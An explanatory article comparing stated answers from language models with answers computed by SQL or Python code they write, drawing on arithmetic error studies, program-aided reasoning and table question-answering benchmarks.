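# Having language models write queries and code instead of stating computed answers

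## Two ways to get a number from a language model

A language model is a computer program that writes text. Its developers train it on a very large amount of writing to predict which word, or piece of a word, is likely to come next, and it writes a reply by predicting one after another. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models. Businesses and hospitals now also use these models to answer questions about their own records, and the answer is very often a number.

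The model can supply that number in two ways. In a *stated answer*, the model writes the digits itself, just as it writes every other word, and no program computes the number. In an *executed answer*, the model writes a program, and a computer runs it on the actual data to get the number. Someone who sees "160" on a screen may not be able to tell which kind it is, although the two kinds fail in different places and an executed answer leaves far more that can be checked.

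Researchers proposed the second design for arithmetic in 2022. *PAL* (Gao, Madaan and colleagues, 2022) had a model turn word problems into short Python programs. In one worked example given to the model, Roger has five tennis balls and buys two cans of three. One line of code sets the number of balls to 5, the next multiplies 2 by 3, and the last adds the two numbers. The Python interpreter, the software that runs the code, computes the answer, 11, so the model doesn't have to. *Program of Thoughts Prompting* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2022) separated understanding a problem from calculating its answer in much the same way. *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (Hu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) traces today's agents back to these two papers. Agents are systems in which a model works through a task in many steps, calling on databases, search engines and other software. For databases,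 *Data Agents* (Li and Luo, 2026) describes a shift from experts writing queries by hand to agents writing them, and lists correctness and trust among the open questions.

### A shop's two tables

A database stores information in tables. Each row of a table describes one thing, and each column holds one kind of fact about it. Suppose a small shop had three orders in March 2026:

| order_id | region | amount | status | ordered_at |
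|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | North | 100 | paid | 3 March |
| 2 | South | 60 | paid | 31 March, 15:00 |
| 3 | North | 40 | refunded | 12 March |

The last column holds a time of day for every order, but only for order 2 will it matter. A second table, called items, lists what each order contained:

| order_id | product |
|---|---|
| 1 | kettle |
| 1 | teapot |
| 2 | lamp |
| 3 | rug |

The *schema* of a database lists its tables, their columns, and how the tables connect. This database has a table of orders with five columns and a table of items with two, linked by the order number. The schema doesn't contain the orders themselves, so a model given only the schema has not been shown any amounts.

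*SQL* is the standard language for asking questions of such a database, and a question written in it is a *query*. A query describes the result the user wants, and the database software works out how to produce it. *Text-to-SQL* is the task of turning a question in ordinary language into a query. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (Dave, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) gives the example "How many orders were placed in 2023?", which becomes `SELECT COUNT(*) FROM Orders WHERE year = 2023;`. The words "how many" become `COUNT(*)`, and "in 2023" becomes `year = 2023`, the condition a row must meet to be counted.

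Some questions need both tables. To find out which products went to the North, a query has to match each item with its order. It does this with a *join*, which combines rows from two tables that share a value, here the order number. The joined table has four rows. Order 1 appears twice, once with the kettle and once with the teapot, and both rows show its amount of 100. A join can also lose rows. *Joins Between Tables*, a chapter of the manual for the PostgreSQL database system, shows a query that joins weather reports to a list of cities. Hayward has a weather report but isn't in the list, so an ordinary join drops it. An outer join keeps Hayward and leaves the missing columns empty.

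### The same question answered twice

The shop's owner asks, "What did we take in March?" The owner means the money the shop has kept from March orders, so the refunded order does not count, and the intended answer is 100 + 60 = 160.

To get a stated answer, someone pastes the orders table into the model's input as text and adds the question. *TableRoute* (Wang, Gan and Qi, 2026) calls this the direct route. The model writes "You took 160 in March." It may first write out some reasoning (orders 1 and 2 are paid, 100 plus 60 makes 160). This *chain of thought* often helps, but the model still writes every figure in it itself. This route doesn't work when the table is too long for the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at one time.

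For an executed answer, the model receives the question and the schema, perhaps with a few sample rows, and writes a query:

```sql
SELECT SUM(amount)
FROM orders
WHERE status = 'paid'
  AND ordered_at >= '2026-03-01'
  AND ordered_at <  '2026-04-01';
```

The first two lines add up the amounts in the orders table. The remaining lines limit the sum to paid orders from the start of March up to, but not including, the start of April. The PostgreSQL wiki's *Don't Do This*, a list of common mistakes, recommends writing the end date this way for columns that hold times. A date without a time means midnight at the start of that day, so a range ending at "31 March" would leave out an order placed at three that afternoon. The query does not use the items table because all the amounts are in the orders table. The database returns 160, and the model, or the software around it, puts the number into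 a sentence.

The model can also write Python instead of SQL. Hu, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Text-to-Python against Text-to-SQL*, treat the two as forms of the same task, which is to write a program that answers a question when run on the given data. The practical difference is that a database has built-in rules for matters such as missing values, while a Python script often has to spell them out.

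Excel offers both designs. Microsoft's *COPILOT Function* documents a formula that sends a written request and a range of cells to a model and puts the reply in the sheet. Microsoft advises against using it for numerical calculations and recommends ordinary formulas such as SUM for anything that must be accurate or reproducible. The function uses a small model from April 2025, so this advice is poor evidence of how well the best current models do arithmetic. Microsoft's *What is Copilot in Excel?* describes the other design, an assistant that can write formulas and summary tables into the workbook, where Excel calculates them. Microsoft still tells users to verify whatever the assistant creates.

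### Where each design can fail

To state the right answer, the model has to interpret the question as the owner meant it, read the right values from the table, and add them correctly. If it includes the refund, it gets 200, which is an error of interpretation. If it skips order 2, it has misread the table, and if it adds 100 and 60 and gets 150, it has made an arithmetic error. The last two errors are unlikely with three rows but become more likely as the table grows.

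An executed answer also begins with interpretation, and running code doesn't prevent the model from misunderstanding the question. The model must next write a query that expresses what it understood. In the text-to-SQL literature, a query must be valid SQL and, as Dave and colleagues put it, its result must coincide with the answer the question implies. The database enforces only the first requirement, so a misspelled column name stops the run with an error message, while a query for the wrong thing can run without one. The schema also may not show every detail the query needs, such as whether the shop records a settled order as "paid", "PAID" or "P". Finally, the number the database returned must reach the reader unchanged and with the right description.

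Some of the errors probably come from the step that both designs share. Hu, Hou and colleagues sorted the errors that models made on a set of 1,534 database questions, answered once in SQL and once in Python. Wrong filter conditions, the counterpart of a wrong `WHERE` line in the shop's query, were the largest group in both, at 32.7% of errors in SQL and 31.7% in Python. The researchers attribute these to misread intent, such as a vague reference to time or a threshold the user never stated. That is probably right for many cases, although a model could also understand the question and code the condition badly.

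Wang and colleagues examined 200 wrong answers at each of three table sizes, from systems of both designs, and classified each by its first error. The most common error was a mismatch between the question and the table's columns or values, which accounted for 42.3% of failures overall. On tables too big for the context window, which a program has to process, it accounted for 52%. Because these are shares of failures, they don't show that mismatches happen more often on big tables, but they do show that mismatches still occur when the model writes code.

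### Multiplying the steps

The chance that an executed answer is right can be written as a product:

P(correct) = P(interpretation) × P(query given interpretation) × P(faithful report)

The middle factor is the chance that the model writes a correct query when it has understood the question. If the three factors are, for illustration, 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99, their product is about 0.85. Of 1,000 questions, the model misinterprets 100. It understands the other 900 but writes a wrong query for 45 of them, then misreports the result for 8 or 9 of the remaining 855. About 846 answers are correct. The product can never exceed its smallest factor, so with these values the model would still get 10% of answers wrong even if it made no errors in writing queries or reporting results.

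The formula rests on three assumptions. One is that the computer does exactly what the program prescribes. Gao and colleagues assume the same when they write that any complex computation can come out accurately "given the correctly generated program". This assumption is safe for a sum of money if the column has a suitable type. The PostgreSQL wiki advises against the database's own "money" type, which cannot hold fractions of a cent, and recommends a numeric type instead.

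Assuming that the data is sound is much bolder. *Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent* (Xu, Suresh and Tang, 2026) shows an employee asking why use of one feature dipped in December. The cause was a logging fault that began on 13 November 2025 and made the recorded usage too low. A perfect query on those records would have returned a wrong number, and no factor in the product would have reflected the error.

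The formula also leaves out answers that are right by luck. If a new shop's table held only March orders, a query with no date condition would also return 160, and its answer would stay correct until April orders were added. The share of right answers in a test can therefore be higher than the share of right queries.

The probability that a stated answer is correct is also a product, with reading the values and adding them in place of writing the query and reporting its result. Both products include interpretation, so if it succeeds equally often in the two designs, only the other factors affect the comparison. For the executed answer, these multiply to 0.95 × 0.99, or about 94%. For the stated answer, suppose that a model reads each row correctly with probability 0.999, that errors on different rows are independent, and that it always adds correctly. It then succeeds 99.7% of the time on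 three rows, which beats the query, but drops below 94% at a little over 60 rows and to 37% at 1,000. The query is five lines long whether the table has three rows or three million. Real models do not make errors at a fixed rate per row, so the exact crossover point is hypothetical, but there is still reason to expect one because more rows give the model more chances to misread a value.

### What a reviewer has to go on

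Someone who doubts a stated answer of 160 has only the number and perhaps some sentences of reasoning, so they must redo the calculation from the orders to check it. Asking the model again doesn't replace this check, because the reply may differ. Microsoft tells users of its spreadsheet function that results may change over time even when the inputs stay the same.

If the system keeps and shows the program it ran, users can check how it got the answer. The shop's accountant can see `status = 'paid'` and know that refunds are excluded. If the owner had wanted sales before refunds, the accountant can delete that condition, run the query again and get 200. The original query will return 160 every time it runs on unchanged data. The agent that Xu and colleagues built for OpenAI's staff also lists its assumptions beside each answer and links to the results of the queries it ran. This matters because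 the agent sometimes has to guess. For example, if a user asks about business growth without giving a period and doesn't reply when asked for one, the agent may assume the last seven or 30 days.

People do not always read a program they are able to read, or read it well. The same article shows a query of more than 180 lines and acknowledges that it is hard to tell whether it joins the right tables. OpenAI's staff have some 70,000 datasets to choose from, many of them similar, and a reviewer who does not know how two datasets differ will get little help from reading the query.

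Many systems mix the two designs. Some use a program to cut a long table down to the relevant rows and let the model answer from those; others compute a total and give it to the model as a hint. The kind of answer depends on whether a program or the model produced the final number. In *Answering clinicians' questions over trial evidence tables with verifiable, feedback-driven language models*, Roy Choudhury, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) use a query to choose which clinical trials an answer covers. A short program, or the model if the program can't do it, then works out facts that the table does not record, such as a drug's class. They chose the trials with a query because an expert will notice a wrong drug class next to the drug's name but can't tell from the page that a trial is missing.

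## Arithmetic done by the model and arithmetic handed to a program

When a model states a total, it has to do the addition itself. Errors in this addition are easiest to study on numbers far longer than any shop's takings, because models then make enough errors to sort. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) gave six models 100 additions at every length from 1 to 100 digits, or 10,000 problems per model. Each problem had two numbers of the same length with random digits, and the prompt asked for just the answer. Even with lenient marking, which accepted a reply that contained the right sum next to a wrong one, every model's accuracy fell well below 100% as the numbers grew, and most models already made a noticeable share of errors at 20 digits.

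### Slipped digits and wrong carries

People add long numbers on paper by writing one under the other with the digits lined up, then adding each column from the right. When a column comes to 10 or more, they carry a 1 into the next column. Most of the models' wrong answers look like a failure to line up the digits or to carry.

In a *misalignment error*, one of the numbers is shifted out of line with the other before they are added. The correct sum of 555,555 and 123,456 is 679,011. Shifting the first number one place to the left makes it 5,555,550 and the sum 5,679,006. Bie and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned if its first six digits matched those of a sum with a shift of up to ten places. A random answer would pass this test about once in 50,000 times.

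In a *close carry error*, the model carries when the digits in a column add up to 9, or doesn't carry when they add up to 10. The units digits of 10 + 19 add up to 9, so a needless carry gives 39 instead of 29. The units digits of 11 + 19 add up to 10, so a missed carry gives 20 instead of 30.

Misalignment and close carry errors made up 92.4% of the wrong answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 87.9% of those from Claude Opus 4.1 and 62.9% of those from GPT-5. Gemma 3 27B, a smaller Google model, had the lowest share, at 55.6%. Claude's errors were mostly wrong carries, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 mostly misaligned the digits. Some models also produced runaway answers, which were at least 50% longer than the correct sum and sometimes thousands of digits long.

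Some of these errors are much easier to notice than others. The misaligned sum above is more than eight times too large, but a wrong carry can be much harder to spot. For example, 4,210 + 3,590 is 7,800, and a model that drops the carry from the tens column writes 7,700, which looks just as plausible.

Misalignment may come partly from how models read digits. A model takes in text as *tokens*, chunks that can be a word, part of a word or a few digits. GPT-5's tokenizer splits a number into groups of three digits from the left, with any remainder in a shorter group at the end, so 12345678 becomes 123, 456 and 78. GPT-5 was more accurate when the numbers' length was a multiple of three, which leaves no shorter group. The size of the slips also fits this explanation. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o, which seem to use three-digit groups too, most often slipped by three places, while the Gemini and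 Gemma models, which seem to read digits one at a time, usually slipped by one. But the models that read single digits made more misalignment errors overall, so splitting every number into single digits would not fix the problem.

Wrong carries look more like chance. Suppose a model gets each close carry wrong with probability p, regardless of how it did on the others. A sum with n close carries then escapes these errors with probability

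(1 − p)^n

About one column in five is a close carry. If p were 1%, a 20-digit sum, with about four close carries, would have no carry error 96% of the time, while a 100-digit sum, with about 20, would have none 82% of the time. To test the formula, Bie and colleagues selected sums with exactly 15 close carries and set p for each model to match its overall error rate. The formula predicts how many carries the model will get right before its first error. The real counts were often close to the prediction, especially for Gemma 3 27B. Several models did better than predicted on the last close carry, near the right-hand end of the number.

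*The Shape of Addition* (2026) proposes that 9 and 10 are the risky totals because the model keeps a rough estimate of what the columns to the right contribute and rounds it down to get the carry. In 10 + 19, the units contribute 9/10, or 0.9, which rounds down to 0, but noise of just 0.1 would raise the estimate to 1 and produce a false carry. In 10 + 14, the units contribute 0.4, so the noise would have to add 0.6. The noise depends on how hard the problem is, partly because a long problem spreads the model's attention more thinly. If that is right, p rises with length, and measuring it on short sums would underestimate the errors on long ones.

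Bie and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro with a tool for running Python. It usually wrote a short script for the sum and did much better than without the tool. The remaining errors came from problems where it didn't use the tool or miscopied the result.

### Averages and standard deviations

Questions about data often call for more than a sum. *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings* (Kreitner, Hager and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on nine numerical tasks and told them not to use tools. Two of the tasks were the average and the standard deviation, which measures how widely numbers scatter around their average. The lists held only two to five numbers, but these had up to 15 significant digits, and an exact answer had to match on all 15. The paper tested several models twice, once with the most reasoning the settings allowed and once with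 little or none. Reasoning here means the chain of thought a model writes before its answer, often hidden from the user.

| Model | Reasoning | Addition | Average | Standard deviation | Tokens per standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | most | 98.4% | 73.8% | 34.4% | 19,709 |
| GPT-5 | least | 76.6% | 33.2% | 3.8% | 21 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | most | 91.0% | 67.6% | 8.8% | 9,281 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | least | 82.2% | 55.8% | 4.4% | 165 |
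| DeepSeek v3.1 | most | 92.4% | 71.2% | 11.0% | 11,486 |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | none | 74.6% | 42.6% | 3.4% | 13 |

Reasoning more than doubled GPT-5's accuracy on averages and raised its accuracy on standard deviations ninefold, but the model used nearly 20,000 tokens for each standard deviation. These figures may overstate the accuracy of GPT-5 and Gemini, because tools were banned but nobody outside the companies can confirm that the models didn't use them.

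The exact scores are also stricter than most uses require. Kreitner and colleagues computed a second score that approximates the share of leading digits the model got right. With the least reasoning, GPT-5 scored 58.2% on averages, or eight to nine correct digits out of 15. A manager who wants an average to the nearest cent would accept many of the answers marked wrong in the table. With the same setting, GPT-5 scored 16.5% on standard deviations, or two to three digits, which is too rough for many purposes. With the most reasoning, the scores rose to 96.1% for averages and 74.4% for standard deviations.

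Some of the errors on standard deviations may come from the choice of definition rather than from arithmetic. One common definition divides by the number of values in the list, and another divides by one fewer, which suits a sample from a larger group. The numbers 2 and 4 have a standard deviation of 1 under the first definition and about 1.41 under the second. The test specified only "the std of the list", and the formulas that Kreitner and colleagues discuss divide by the full number of values. A model that calculated perfectly with the other definition would presumably have been marked wrong. A program at least makes the choice visible, since Python has separate functions, `pstdev` for the first definition and `stdev` for the second. Someone who receives only the answer 1.41 has to guess which definition the model used.

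### Products without written working

The models in that table date from 2025, and some later ones do far better without reasoning. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) tested 13 models on 1,000 products of two four-digit numbers. The models had their reasoning switched off, saw ten solved examples and had to answer immediately. GPT-5.5 got 98.5% right, while GPT-5.2, an earlier model from the same company, got 33.2%. Qwen3.5-397B, an open model from Alibaba, got 99.3%, and Claude Opus 4.6 got 65.7%. The paper warns against reading these figures as a ranking, partly because the form of the reply could not be controlled equally well for every model. Still, the results for GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5-397B refute the general claim that language models cannot multiply without writing out the steps.

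A model that is accurate at single multiplications may still fail at calculations with several steps. Baherwani and colleagues also tested models on expressions with five to seven nested operations. GPT-5.5 answered 99.8% correctly, Claude Opus 4.6 61.7%, and Qwen3.5-397B, the most accurate model on single multiplications, only 18.9%.

Wrong products tend to be hard to spot, at least in small models. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) gave five small open models 16,991 multiplications of up to three digits by four. Qwen3.5-2B got 56.4% right, and its wrong answers were off by 1.1% on average. An error of that size in 99 × 55, which is 5,445, is about 60. Someone who estimated the product as 100 × 55, or 5,500, would find a wrong answer of 5,505 more convincing than the right one.

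The noise hypothesis from addition did not explain these errors. For products of two-digit numbers, it fitted Qwen3.5-2B's error rates worse than a flat line did. Bolton and colleagues found instead that 92.7% of this model's wrong digits in the tens column had the same parity as the correct digit. Picking wrong digits at random would give about 44%. The Llama and Gemma models showed no such pattern, so small models probably do not all multiply in the same way. The 1.1% figure may not hold for larger models either.

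### Writing a program instead of a solution

Program-aided reasoning leaves the calculation to a computer, as in the example of Roger's tennis balls. When Gao and colleagues introduced PAL in 2022, they got models to work this way without any extra training. They put a few such examples at the start of the prompt, each with a program where a written solution would normally stand. The examples leave out the final answers, because the model never has to produce one. The prompt ends with a new question, and the model continues the pattern by writing a program for it. Suppose the new question is one that Gao and colleagues use to introduce their method. A bakery bakes 200 loaves, sells 93 in the morning and 39 in the afternoon, and gets six unsold loaves back from a grocery store. How many does it have left? A program in the same style would be:

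```python
loaves_baked = 200
sold_morning = 93
sold_afternoon = 39
loaves_returned = 6
answer = loaves_baked - sold_morning - sold_afternoon + loaves_returned
```

Python returns 74. A model using chain of thought wrote 200 − 132 − 6 = 62. Its arithmetic was correct, but it subtracted the returned loaves instead of adding them. If it had written a minus sign before `loaves_returned` in a program, Python would also have returned 62.

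The variable names in these programs affect the model's accuracy, although Python would run them with any names. When Gao and colleagues replaced the names in the examples with random characters and removed the comments, accuracy on two other reasoning tasks fell below that of chain of thought. The model also has to be good enough at programming. Chain of thought did better than PAL with an early model that wrote code poorly.

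The main tests used Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code. GSM8K is a set of grade-school word problems, and Gao and colleagues made GSM-HARD from it by replacing one number in each question with a random whole number of up to seven digits. In object counting, the model has to count, for instance, the vegetables in a list of vegetables and furniture.

| Test | Answer only | Chain of thought | Program run by Python |
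|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 19.7% | 65.6% | 72.0% |
| GSM-HARD | 5.0% | 23.1% | 61.2% |
| Object counting | 37.6% | 73.0% | 96.7% |

Larger numbers widened the gap between chain of thought and PAL from 6.4 percentage points to 38.1. To find out why, Gao and colleagues took 25 questions and compared the chains of thought that Codex wrote for the small and the large numbers. In 16 cases the reasoning was almost identical, so the model had most likely made a calculation error. In the other nine, something else may have gone wrong. PAL also lost 10.8 points on GSM-HARD, even though Python handles seven-digit numbers as easily as small ones. A random large number can make a story about a bakery absurd, which may make it harder for a model to work out what to calculate.

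In object counting, Codex still had to decide that a cauliflower is a vegetable and a chair is not. It wrote a list of the vegetables with their quantities, which Python added up. Handing the addition to Python removed most of the errors, so keeping a running count over a long list was evidently the harder part for Codex.

Majority voting also narrows the gap between chain of thought and PAL. When Gao and colleagues had the model solve each GSM8K problem 40 times and took the most common answer, chain of thought rose to 78.0% and PAL to 80.4%, which cut the gap to 2.4 points. This is probably because calculation errors produce many different wrong numbers, while correct solutions all agree. Voting doesn't help if the model misreads the question the same way every time, and generating 40 solutions takes about 40 times as much computation as generating one. Hu and colleagues' survey of how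 agents use tools describes a similar method for programs, MathPrompter, which has a model write several Python functions for the same problem and checks whether their results agree.

Program of Thoughts, the parallel method by Chen and colleagues, appeared shortly after PAL. Chen and colleagues tested it only on mathematical problems, while Gao and colleagues also tested PAL on tasks such as reasoning about dates and the positions of colored objects.

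### Running the code makes the difference

Gao and colleagues found that Codex solved 72.0% of GSM8K when it wrote programs and Python ran them, but only 23.2% when it had to work out the programs' output itself. The lower score was barely above what Codex achieved when it gave only an answer, which suggests that the improvement came mostly from running the code rather than from more careful reasoning while writing it.

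Tong, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?*, repeated the comparison on a larger scale. They gave six models 1,113 problems from 40 kinds of task, including arithmetic, sorting and finding routes through networks. The answers were right 17.2% of the time when the models reasoned in words, 17.4% when they wrote a program and worked through it themselves, and 48.8% when Python ran the same programs.

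Because both methods used the same programs, Tong and colleagues could split the difference between them into two parts:

gain from running the code = P(Python right, model wrong) − P(model right, Python wrong)

The two probabilities were 33.1% and 1.6%, so the gain was 31.5 points. The models therefore went wrong on about two-thirds of the programs for which Python returned the right answer. They almost never noticed and corrected a fault in a program as they worked through it.

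The six models included Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini, neither of which was among the strongest in 2026, but Tong and colleagues report that the results generally held on a smaller test with frontier models. Even with Python, just over half the answers were wrong. In those cases the program was wrong or didn't run, and a more reliable way of executing it would not have helped.

### Models trained to use a code tool

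Codex had only a few examples to go by. Developers now also use *reinforcement learning* to train models to use code. The model attempts many problems, and the training makes it more likely to repeat the kinds of attempt that reach right answers. Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-8B this way on 10,000 mathematics problems, with access to Python.

Lin and Xu's main argument for the tool is that code can be much shorter than working in words. A program can check every number up to ten million with a loop that takes a few dozen tokens, and the loop is no longer for a billion numbers than for ten. A model that works in words has to write something for each check, so with any limit on the length of its reply, some problems are too large to finish. Lin and Xu also prove a more abstract result about an idealized function whose outputs are random. A model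 that cannot run the function has to guess, and its chance of guessing an output of m binary digits is 1 in 2^m. The result is sound but has little bearing on ordinary arithmetic, where a model without a tool can follow the rules of addition instead of guessing.

Lin and Xu then compared the trained model, which could use Python, with a text-only model on 512 difficult competition problems. Each model had 256 attempts at each problem and succeeded if any answer was right. On 15.4% of the problems, the model with Python succeeded and the text-only model did not. The reverse happened on 1.8%. The advantage of having Python was largest on problems that suit a standard algorithm, but it was still about nine percentage points on the most abstract ones. The model sometimes used Python for more than calculation, testing a conjecture on many cases before attempting a proof.

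These results show what a model can solve in the best of 256 attempts, but someone who asks a question usually gets only one answer. The text-only model also appears to have been the original Qwen3-8B, without the extra training. That difference is less unfair than it sounds, because earlier work cited by Lin and Xu found that text-only training often improves a model's first attempt without widening the range of problems it can solve in many attempts.

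Running code more often does not by itself produce better answers. When Lin and Xu changed a model's training to encourage earlier use of code, the model ran code 3.3 times per problem instead of 1.3, but its accuracy on a set of competition problems stayed about the same.

A model with a code tool may run a program and still answer from its own reasoning. *Teaching Language Models to Think in Code* (2026) describes a check for this, which looks for the final answer in the output of the programs the model ran. By this measure, several models that use code took a large share of their final answers from reasoning in words, and these count as stated answers even though the models also wrote code.

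### When code takes the place of reasoning

*From Proof to Program* (Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2025) found that giving models a code tool has a drawback that accuracy does not measure. The researchers collected 1,679 competition problems on which a program helps but cannot supply the whole solution, and tested seven models on 1,000 of them, with and without the tool. The tool raised average accuracy from 37.8% to 43.3%. OpenAI's o4-mini gained 19.3 points and GPT-5 gained 4.4, while GPT-4.1-mini lost 1.3.

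The researchers then looked at how the models had reached their correct answers. In one example, a model had to find the smallest possible value of a quantity. Without the tool, it derived the value step by step. With the tool, it tried many cases and reported the smallest result, which happened to be correct, without showing that no smaller value was possible. According to Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, models with a code tool may also stop too early once a program returns a plausible output. The models' errors shifted from arithmetic toward faulty logic and unsupported assumptions.

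The average effect on reasoning was small. GPT-5, as the judge, preferred the solution written without the tool in 52.4% of comparisons overall, but for o4-mini and Claude Opus 4 it preferred the solutions written with the tool. A language model's preference is weak evidence about the quality of a proof. The researchers also inspected some solutions themselves and found the problem in about 55% of those their measures marked as high risk.

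These findings don't contradict those of Lin and Xu, since a tool can increase the number of right answers while weakening the reasons given for them. Weaker reasons matter less for some questions, such as the total of a shop's paid orders, which needs no proof beyond the calculation. The tendency to stop at a plausible output is more worrying there, because a model that gets a believable total may not check whether it should have left out the refunds.

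### How much of the advantage is left

The strongest models of late 2026 no longer have much need for Python when doing arithmetic on numbers of everyday size. In *Sketchpad*, Mohsenvand (2026) gave ten models 220 problems, with sums of 10 to 1,000 digits and products of numbers with 2 to 20 digits. Each model could write up to 32,768 tokens per problem. GPT-6.1 Sol solved 217, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 216 and Gemini 4 Argon solved 207. All three got every product right and made errors only on the 40 sums with 300 or 1,000 digits. Five open models solved between 149 and 199 problems, and failed mostly because they ran out of tokens on the longest ones.

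The large numbers in GSM-HARD had at most seven digits. A model that can multiply 20-digit numbers is very unlikely to gain 38 points from Python on such questions, so most of PAL's original advantage there has probably disappeared for these models. It may well persist for small or cheap models, and for anyone who turns reasoning off to save time. A program is still better for calculations with very many steps. It is also cheaper, because a few dozen tokens of Python can replace the thousands that a reasoning model may use to compute one standard deviation.

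The remaining errors are also hard to detect. The three wrong sums from GPT-6.1 Sol were complete answers in the same form as the correct ones, and the model had plenty of tokens left, so nobody could have identified them without redoing the addition. Python adds whole numbers of any length exactly, so a user does not have to wonder whether it added a particular pair correctly.

Mohsenvand proves that if each step of a calculation can depend on all the earlier steps, as in a chain of thought, no finite set of tests can guarantee that longer calculations will be correct. For any such set, the proof constructs an artificial model that passes every test but fails on a longer problem. A good score therefore can't rule out that GPT-6.1 Sol behaves like this, though the proof doesn't show that it does.

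Mohsenvand's own system avoids the problem by limiting the model's input. A small model reads three cells of a sheet at a time and writes a digit, a carry and the next operation, while an ordinary program moves it along the sheet. Only 2,446 inputs are possible. Mohsenvand checked the model on all of them, which guarantees correct steps for numbers of any length, provided the program around the model works as intended. On a laptop, sums of up to 20 digits typically took two seconds, far longer than a calculator needs.

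Mohsenvand also trained a version of this model to hold a conversation and use the sheet when a question needed exact arithmetic. In a test on new phrasings, this version set up the wrong calculation for about 7% of the word problems, and exact arithmetic could not correct those errors.

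## Reading a table compared with running code on it

To answer a question about a table, a model first has to find the numbers it needs, usually among many irrelevant rows and columns, whereas in an arithmetic test the numbers are in the question.

### What the model receives

When someone pastes a table into a prompt, the model receives it as one long string of text. The shop's first order becomes something like "1, North, 100, paid, 3 March", and the heading "amount" appears only once, at the top. A thousand rows down, the model has to use a number's position in its row to work out that it is an amount.

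The model needs one row to look up the status of order 2. A longer table has more rows to search, but the model still has only one value to read. It needs every matching row to compute a total, and a longer table usually has more of them.

*ASTRA* (2026) describes a question about how many of a table's 46 rows had an empty summary, to which the right answer was 26. In one system, the model went through the rows in its chain of thought and counted 29 because it mistook some filled cells for empty ones. Another system ran a program that left out the "is empty" condition and returned 46. Someone who knew the table's length would be more likely to question 46 than 29.

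Some models struggle to compute totals even when they have the right rows. *TableRouter* (Bolourani, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested small models on 45 questions, nearly all of them counts, giving them exactly the rows that determined each answer. Qwen2.5-7B, from 2024, got 40.0% right, while the newer Qwen3.5-9B got 86.7%. When the researchers added statistics that a program had computed from the same rows, the scores rose to 80.0% and 93.3%. Those statistics could contain the answer itself, so the higher scores mostly show how well a model picks out a number already in its prompt.

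Longer inputs make the task harder well before they reach a model's limit. *Oolong* (2025) tested models on questions that require combining information from all over a long text. Gemini 3 Pro's score fell from 90.9% on inputs of 8,000 tokens to 62.4% on inputs of 128,000, and GPT-5's fell from 85.6% to 46.4%. Tidier formatting may not help much. In *OpenQlaw* (2026), which describes an assistant for analyzing images of very thin materials, a model counting records in its prompt gave exact counts much less often beyond about 15 records. Giving the model the records in a cleaner structure raised the share of exact counts by about 2 percentage points, which could be chance, and having a program count them raised it by another 58 points.

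Some tables are too large to fit in a model's context window. Nearly all the models in *Oolong* accept at least 200,000 tokens, but the tables in BirdQA, a set of questions adapted from a text-to-SQL benchmark, average 5.7 million tokens. Software can select the most relevant rows and give the model only those, which may be enough for a lookup but not for an exact total. Bolourani and colleagues use the example of a table with 48,213 car listings, 1,284 of which are Toyotas made after 2015. If the prompt has room for only some of those Toyotas, their average price may differ from the average for all 1,284, and the sum of their prices will be too low. A query can use all 1,284 rows without the model reading any of them.

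### Where the wrong answers come from

The wrong answers that Wang and colleagues sorted also show how errors changed with table size. Here, a short table has fewer than 4,000 tokens, and a long one has more but still fits in the model's input.

| First error | Short tables | Long tables | Tables beyond the input limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misread meaning | 44% | 31% | 52% |
| Wrong calculation | 24% | 28% | – |
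| Wrong or overlooked part of the table | 17% | 26% | – |
| Faulty reduction or program | 7% | 11% | 41% |
| Other | 8% | 4% | 7% |

In 42.3% of all failures, the model mismatched the question and the table, for example by choosing the wrong one of two similar columns or misunderstanding a condition. Calculation errors accounted for 17.4% of all failures, but about a quarter of failures on tables that models could read. The overall share is lower because a program did the calculating when a table exceeded the input limit, and Wang and colleagues counted any mistake in that calculation as a faulty program.

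The researchers also measured how accuracy changed with table length when models read the whole table. Between tables of up to 2,048 tokens and those above 6,144, accuracy fell from 78.5% to 68.7% on questions that only required picking out columns, and from 74.7% to 44.9% on totals, counts and averages. On questions that required further arithmetic, such as a difference or a ratio, it fell from 88.9% to 52.6%, although this result is based on only about 100 questions. Accuracy fell most when the model had to combine many values or calculate with them, tasks that a query does exactly.

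### Three routes on the same questions

*Reduction* is one way to combine the two designs. The model plans steps such as filtering and sorting, software carries them out, and the model answers from the smaller table that remains. Tyagi, Gupta and Bouri (2025) describe such a system in *Agentic LLMs for Question Answering over Tabular Data*. It used SQL to fetch rows and GPT-4o to answer from them. It scored 70.5% on full tables and 71.7% on versions cut to at most 20 rows, so the length of the original table made little difference.

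Wang and colleagues compared direct reading, reduction and execution, applying each to every question it could handle. They also tested their own system, TableRoute, which chooses one of the three for each question. The scores are averages over three models.

| Questions | Average table length | Direct reading | Reduction | Execution | TableRoute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiTQ, mostly short Wikipedia tables | 843 tokens | 75.2% | 73.8% | 64.6% | 78.8% |
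| WTQ-L, longer Wikipedia tables | 3,819 tokens | 41.0% | 61.3% | 59.5% | 67.6% |
| BirdQA, mostly very large tables | 5.7 million tokens | – | – | 70.4% | 75.7% |

On short tables, models scored more than ten points higher when they read the table than when they ran code on it. This is probably partly because Wikipedia tables often put a number and a note in the same cell, which a model can read easily but a query may fail to match. On longer tables, they scored 18.5 points higher when they ran code. The size of this gap depends on how the model reads the table, since GPT-4o-mini, one of the three models, scored 58.1% on the same longer tables in a separate test with chain of thought.

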